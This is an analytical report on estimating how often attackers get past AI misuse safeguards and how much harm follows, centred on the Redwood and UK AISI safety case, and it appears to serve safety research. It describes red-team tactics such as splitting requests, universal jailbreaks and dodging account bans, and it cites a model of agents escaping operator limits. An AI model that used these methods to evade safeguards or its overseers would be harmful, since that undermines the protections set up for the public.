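The surest way to learn what a repair does is to make it and repeat the attack. Talokar and colleagues did this with three defences, rerunning each case for up to five attempts so that the attacker could adapt. On Qwen3-Next in English, a filter for malicious prompts lowered the harm score by 4%, OpenAI's moderation service by 12.5%, and an added instruction to refuse harmful plans by 39%. The instruction also lowered the score on harmless tasks by about 6%. It lowered the harm score by 41% on Gemini 3 Flash but only 14% on GPT-5.1, so a measured effect may not carry over to another model.

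### When banned users return or attackers switch

The worked example treats a ban as final, but banned users may open new accounts. If half of them do so immediately and face the same hazards as before, bans remove attackers only half as fast, and the chance that a person succeeds within 30 days rises from 0.285 to 0.396. If all of them return immediately, the chance is 0.593, the same as with no bans. Per-account figures would not show this increase, because each new account has the same hazards as the old one. To measure the rate per person, a company has to link the accounts that belong to each user.

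An attacker can also run several accounts at once. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) applies the formula for independent attempts to a similar case, in which several AI agents might each overstep their limits. Three independent accounts, each with a 28.5% chance of success, would have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the accounts are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 28.5% to 85.5%. It would be near the lower end if they all try the same weakness, unless they share what they learn. Sharing would change the hazards, so the formula would no longer apply.

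Repairs can change the hazards too. Attackers who had relied on A may put their effort into B once A stops working. If this doubles B's hazard to 0.02, misuse after the repair is 0.207 instead of 0.114. If B's hazard rises to 0.03, misuse returns to 0.285. A published jailbreak can also draw in new attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which estimates harm partly from the time attackers spend evading safeguards, assumes in one simulation that a released jailbreak changes neither the rate nor the spacing of attempts. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but it is doubtful if news of the jailbreak attracts people who had not tried before.

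### Do survival studies separate the causes of failure?

Several other teams have applied survival analysis to language models. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many responses a model generates before one is unsafe. They note that a well-trained model may produce no unsafe response within any practical number of tries, which makes the waiting time hard to estimate. Like Topol, they track only one kind of event.

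The same is true of *Time-to-Inconsistency* by Li, Krishnan and Padman (October 2025). They asked nine models 700 exam-style questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages to talk the model out of that answer, and counted the first wrong answer as the event. The data cover 36,951 turns.

Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change of subject between two messages raised the hazard sharply, about 4.7-fold for GPT-4o, while a large total change over the whole conversation seemed to protect the model. They confirmed the second finding with another type of statistical model, but it used totals for each conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate change. A large total change may therefore be partly a result of survival rather than a cause of it.

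Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the risk of failure in the next two turns. In a test on 140 conversations, it gave a warning before the failure in 76% of those that failed, and a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. But it can't predict the kind of failure, because they counted every wrong answer as the same event, whether the model had given in to pressure, made something up or misunderstood the instruction. They list this as a limitation and suggest labelling the types of error in future work.

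Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (September 2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, come closer to separating causes. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. In each of 84,540 runs, an agent from one of eight model families had 20 steps in which to keep waiting or take the smaller reward. The agent took the smaller reward early in about 17% of runs.

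Bogdanov and colleagues then sorted 13,780 of these failures by the reason the agent gave just before it stopped waiting. Impulse accounted for 37% and weighing costs and benefits for 34%, and the rest fell into five other categories. Impulse fell from 43% of the failures in the early steps to 16% in the late ones, while fatigue rose to 20%.

These are shares of the failures, not hazards. If impulse falls from 43% to 16%, impulsive failures may have become rarer, or the other kinds may have become more common. To tell which, one needs the number of agents still waiting at each step. The published analysis fits one hazard for all reasons together and reports no separate hazard or cumulative incidence for each reason. The cumulative incidences at the end of the test can still be calculated, because only taking the reward could end a run early. They are about 6% of all runs for impulse and slightly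 less for costs and benefits.

In one part of this experiment, removing one reason for failure didn't reduce the total failure rate. Some agents could see what other agents had chosen, and they cited the others' behaviour in 5% of their failures. Agents who couldn't see the others never gave that reason, but they failed about as often (17.8% of runs, against 17.3%), and more of them cited fatigue. The comparison isn't a clean test, because seeing others wait may also have helped some agents hold out. The reasons are also the agents' own statements, which Bogdanov and colleagues don't treat as evidence of what caused the decision.

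Neither study estimates separate hazards for different causes, and neither concerns safeguards against misuse. No published study appears to have done a full competing-risks analysis of such safeguards, with measured hazards for several failure modes and for account bans. The Markov model by Karim and colleagues includes a race between attack and response, but its rates are assumed.

The nearest equivalent is Bouke's model of agents that exceed the limits their operators set. Each attempt ends in approved completion, a safe stop or an escape from the limits, or the agent continues. Safe stopping has the same role as the ban in the worked example. If an agent can't complete its task within the limits and neither stops itself nor is stopped, it will eventually escape, however small the chance on each attempt.

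Bouke also shows why a result for a single number of attempts isn't enough to determine the hazards. If completion and escape each have a hazard of 0.01 per attempt, and nothing else ends a run, 9% of agents escape within ten attempts. If both hazards are 0.10, 45% do. In both cases, half of the agents would eventually escape.

Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that reported everything needed to estimate the competing hazards. Of these, 87 recorded escapes or broken rules, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 recorded both. Seventy-nine counted an agent that ran out of attempts as having failed, which mixes censoring with a real outcome.

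The missing data would not be hard to collect for misuse safeguards. A red team could define an attempt in advance, set the same limit for every series, and record when each series ended and whether a particular failure mode, a ban or the limit ended it. It would also have to log blocked attempts, because a daily hazard of 0.02 could come from 20 attempts a day with a miss rate of 0.001 or from two with a miss rate of 0.01. Better classifiers would help in both cases, but a cap on daily attempts would help much more against the attacker who makes 20 than against the one who makes two.

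## The Redwood and UK AISI safety case: from failure rates to expected harm

The methods described so far give the share of misuse attempts that get through, or the chance that one succeeds within some period. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm would follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in May 2025, sets out one way to estimate that harm. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere.

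A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the assistant with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year, measured, for example, in deaths or money.

Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards and then estimate how many attackers would persist that long, rather than adding or multiplying failure rates.

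### Measuring time instead of misses

Experts on the threat first write a list of harmful requests that covers the steps of a plausible plan. Red team members then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. They can reword requests, split them into parts and try the easiest requests first. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

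The assistant's refusals and the classifiers on its inputs and outputs all operate during this test, so the curve reflects any overlap or interaction between these layers. Testing each layer separately would miss these effects.

Account bans are harder to include. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. So the developer doesn't ban anyone during the main test. Instead, the system notifies red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust it for methods that are illegal to try.

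The developer also updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-team member with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list before the next update, whereas a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. In the test, the update therefore runs after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

Finally, the developer pools the adjusted curves and extrapolates them. The pooled result gives a distribution of evasion times for each number of requests, not only an average.

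### From time to expected harm

A calculation called the uplift model converts evasion times into harm. It needs these inputs:

- a, the number of serious attempts per year, each lasting more than two weeks
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- how long attackers are willing to keep trying
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t), the chance of success after time t without the assistant and with an unprotected one
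- Q, the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker would make to an unprotected assistant
- E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests

Only the last comes from the red team. Experts estimate the others, partly from tests of what the assistant can do.

The model assumes that safeguards delay attackers without changing their plans. Someone who makes r requests needs r/Q days with an unprotected assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with a protected one, and has the same chance of success at the end:

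p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times that attackers are willing to spend)

and the uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R without the assistant.

These numbers are invented because Clymer and colleagues put their example inputs in an online tool instead of in the paper. Suppose attackers would make one request per day of work on their plan. The red team spends an average of 1.5 days evading the safeguards for each request and would incur one ban for every ten requests. Getting a new account takes 5 days, so bans add an average of 0.5 days per request. The safeguards therefore add two days to each day of an attacker's work, and the plan takes three times as long as it would without them.

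There are 50 attempts a year, and each successful one causes $100 million of damage. The table gives the chance of success for attackers willing to spend one, three or nine months.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 6% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 6% |
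| Average | | 0.26% | 4.4% | 0.96% |
| Expected harm per year | | $13 million | $220 million | $48 million |

The last column is the previous one with the times tripled. Three months with the protected assistant are worth one month with the unprotected one, so the chance of success is 1%. (The 0.1% is the chance after a third of a month with the unprotected assistant.)

The protected assistant adds 48 − 13 = $35 million a year, compared with $207 million without safeguards. If the developer's limit is $50 million, the assistant passes.

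More than half of the added harm comes from the 10% of attackers who keep trying for nine months. If they made up 20% of attackers, and the one-month group shrank to 50%, the uplift would be $54.5 million and the assistant would fail. No red team can measure that share, because it depends on how determined the attackers are, not on how good the safeguards are.

Uplift also depends on the spread of evasion times. Suppose one attacker in ten has a universal jailbreak that takes no time, and the rest still need two days per request. The average evasion time falls only from 2 to 1.8 days, but the uplift rises by half, to about $52 million. The pooled distribution would reflect this if the red team found such a jailbreak as often as attackers do, but an average evasion time would not.

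Clymer and colleagues list independence between attempts as an assumption, but the expected harm does not depend on it; only the chance of at least one success does.

### Does the time add up?

The paper says that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. That is harder than it sounds because uplift is the difference between success with the protected assistant and success without it. Overestimating success with the assistant raises the estimated uplift, which is conservative, but overestimating success without it lowers the estimate.

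Adding the time lost to bans is more defensible than multiplying two miss rates, because the main test measures how often each red-team member would have lost an account, and only the time lost per ban comes from another source. But the addition assumes that each ban delays everyone by about the same amount, and someone who buys a batch of ready-made accounts may lose almost no time. If bans caused no delay, evasion would take 1.5 days per request, and the uplift in the example would rise to about $52 million (by linear interpolation between the success rates in the table). For an attacker who gives up after a ban, a time penalty understates the protection. The competing-risks calculation treated every ban as final, while this one assumes that every banned attacker comes back after a delay. In reality, some attackers probably give up and others return.

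The equation for delays also fails when safeguards are very strong. Suppose they make the plan take nine times as long. An attacker with nine months then gets as far as they would in one month using the assistant without safeguards, and the equation gives a 1% chance of success. But the attacker could stop using the assistant and have a 2% chance. An analyst should use the higher of the two chances, or the assistant will appear to prevent attacks.

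### Is the red team good enough?

The argument requires red-team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, and at least as well resourced. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their hypothetical developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company.

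These rules make a typical red-team member better than a typical attacker, but the number of people also matters. Suppose each of 20 red-team members has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each of 500 outsiders has a 0.5% chance. If they search independently, the red team has a 33% chance of finding at least one, while the outsiders have a 92% chance, and any outsider who finds one could publish it for everyone else to use.

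Clymer and colleagues respond to this by continuing the test after release, with a public bounty for jailbreaks and a red team that also searches social media and black markets. That should catch published jailbreaks quickly, but it may miss one that its discoverer keeps private.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that covers tests of dangerous capabilities, says that red teams will inevitably miss some threats and recommends a margin of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that a red team's failure to find a problem doesn't show that the risk is low, and that results can depend heavily on the team's members, instructions and number of attack rounds. A developer who tests with two differently chosen teams would at least learn how much the curve varies between them.

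### When all the safeguards stop working

The red team's curve describes the safeguards as they are during the test. It doesn't reflect universal jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, although one could defeat every layer at once. Clymer and colleagues address this common cause of failure by simulating what would happen if such a jailbreak appeared.

The simulation starts attempts at random dates and moves each one along the success curve for the protected assistant. When the safeguards stop working on a chosen day, it moves each attempt in progress to the point on the unprotected curve with the same chance of success and continues from there. It then records how expected harm changes over many runs.

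In the worked example, an attacker willing to spend nine months has a 1% chance of success after the first three, the same as after one month with an unprotected assistant. If a jailbreak appears then, the remaining six months bring the attacker to the seven-month point on the unprotected curve, where the chance is about 15%. The chance would have been 6% if the safeguards had kept working and 20% if the jailbreak had existed from the start.

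Harm rises gradually after a jailbreak because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. In the published run, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the danger, which the paper treats as fast enough. But the month starts only when the developer identifies the danger, so the response comes too late if a jailbreak first circulates privately for more than two months.

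The simulation assumes that an assistant with broken safeguards is as useful as one that never had any. This assumption used to be cautious, because jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, but it is now close to accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology questions and found that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models become more capable. The most capable model, Opus 4.6, lost very little performance under nearly all of the attacks when it used its maximum thinking effort.

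This approach replaces the unknown probability of a common failure with the developer's response time, which the developer can control. That is useful, but it works only against slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause great harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. A more capable assistant would also reduce the time available to respond, because attackers would finish sooner.

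### What if a jailbreak attracts new attackers?

The simulation keeps the rate of attempts fixed after a jailbreak. In the example, annual harm eventually reaches $220 million after the safeguards fail completely. If news of the jailbreak doubles the number of attempts from 50 to 100, annual harm reaches $440 million and passes the developer's limit sooner. The three-month delay in the published run doesn't account for such an increase in attempts.

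The same problem affects the uplift model before any jailbreak appears. The model assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so it leaves out people who try only because the assistant makes the task look feasible. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in which AI can change four things: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the increase in risk across the scenarios, and none was dominant. The estimates are uncertain, and Barrett and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but the results are still a reason not to assume that AI affects only the time an attack takes.

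A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar objection to adding up harm over attack techniques and targets. Attacks might multiply if one kind proves very profitable, while victims who lose too much money would improve their defences. These effects work in opposite directions, so a fixed number of attempts isn't necessarily too low. Assuming a fixed number is most doubtful just after a sudden change, which is the case the simulation is meant to cover.

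### Why harm from separate routes doesn't add up

The safety case covers one route to harm and relies on experts to confirm that the assistant poses no serious risk through any other route of the same kind. When attackers choose between several routes, calculating the expected harm for each and adding the results can give a badly wrong total.

Suppose 50 attackers a year can each try one of two routes. Route A succeeds 4% of the time and route B 3%, and each attacker picks whichever open route has the higher success rate. If both are open, all 50 choose A, which gives 2 expected successes. An analyst who assumes 50 attempts on each route gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, because that counts every attacker twice.

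Another analyst counts attackers by the route they use now, which gives 2 successes through A and none through B. The total of 2 is correct, but the figures for each route can't be used to predict what happens when the developer closes a route.

| Routes closed | Route attackers take | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 2.0 |
| A | B | 1.5 |
| B | A | 2.0 |
| Both | – | 0 |

Closing A removes only 0.5 of the 2 successes, because everyone moves to B. Closing B alone removes none. Closing both removes all 2, which is four times the sum of the separate benefits. A developer who judged each safeguard by itself would undervalue the pair and might not build the second one.

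Closing a route can increase harm. If a successful attack through route B does $500 million of damage and one through route A does $100 million, closing A raises expected harm from $200 million to $750 million a year. This happens only if attackers had preferred the easier route to the more destructive one, which is plausible for some criminals but not for someone who wants to do as much damage as possible.

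Attackers can also switch between companies. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly by company and by type of risk, and warns that people blocked by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps them. This complicates the uplift model because its baseline, the risk if this assistant is not released, depends on which other assistants are available. If two companies offer equally capable, unprotected assistants, withdrawing either one changes nothing, because attackers use the other. Each company can correctly report an uplift of zero, even though the two assistants together add $207 million a year in the earlier example. Adding up the uplift figures from different companies therefore doesn't give the harm from the whole industry.

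The correct method starts with one population of attackers and estimates how they would divide among the routes under each set of safeguards. Analysts can then add the harm from each group, since each attacker counts once. Few attempt this, because it requires forecasting how attackers behave. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, which helps to avoid double counting. But to keep the calculation manageable, it avoids steps whose outcome would lead an attacker down a different path, so it leaves out attackers switching between routes.

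### What remains unsolved

A month before the safety case appeared, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". They said there were only underdeveloped methods for turning such tests into a number that could settle a release decision. They also recommended combining several kinds of monitor because their failures are somewhat decorrelated, but noted that research on these combinations had not quantified the benefit.

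The safety case supplies a possible but weak link between failure rates and expected harm. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and most of those parameters are expert judgements. The calculation is probably more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether harm is above or below $50 million. An error in the number of attempts or the damage per success changes both harm estimates by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same even though each estimate is wrong.

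*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and lists open questions. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling the dependence is laborious because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45.

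The effect can be large. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think the assistant is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 20% chance. The average chance per step is 50%, which gives 3% when multiplied over five steps. But the assistant is either strong at every step or weak at every step, so the correct figure is (0.8^5 + 0.2^5)/2, or 16%. The same effect made separately written programs fail together, but here it helps the attacker.

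Jackson and colleagues also point out that most risk models describe one attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting. Because analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios, many estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help to rank safeguards, but a developer who wants to show that harm is below a limit needs an upper bound. Omitting routes makes the total too low, while counting attackers who switch routes more than once makes it too high, so the direction of the overall error may be unknown.

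The workshop participants expected the field to use several risk models and compare their results, as climate scientists do. The list of research priorities includes how to combine the models' outputs and what to tell decision-makers when the models disagree. Checking any of the models against experience is even harder, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.

No AI developer appears to have published an expected-harm estimate of this kind for its own safeguards since May 2025, but the search was limited, so one may exist. Anthropic has invited comments on its proposed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. That framework could help with one input to such an estimate. The nine cyberattack models by Barrett and colleagues are the closest published example, but they estimate what AI adds to attacks, not how much a particular company's safeguards prevent.

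*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that developers should go further and define limits on misuse risk in terms of expected harm. Their estimates would separate the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds (the uplift), and would take into account how a company releases its model. This would make figures from different companies easier to compare, but it would also make the choice of baseline more important, because a company can report a lower uplift by including a competitor's less protected model in the baseline.
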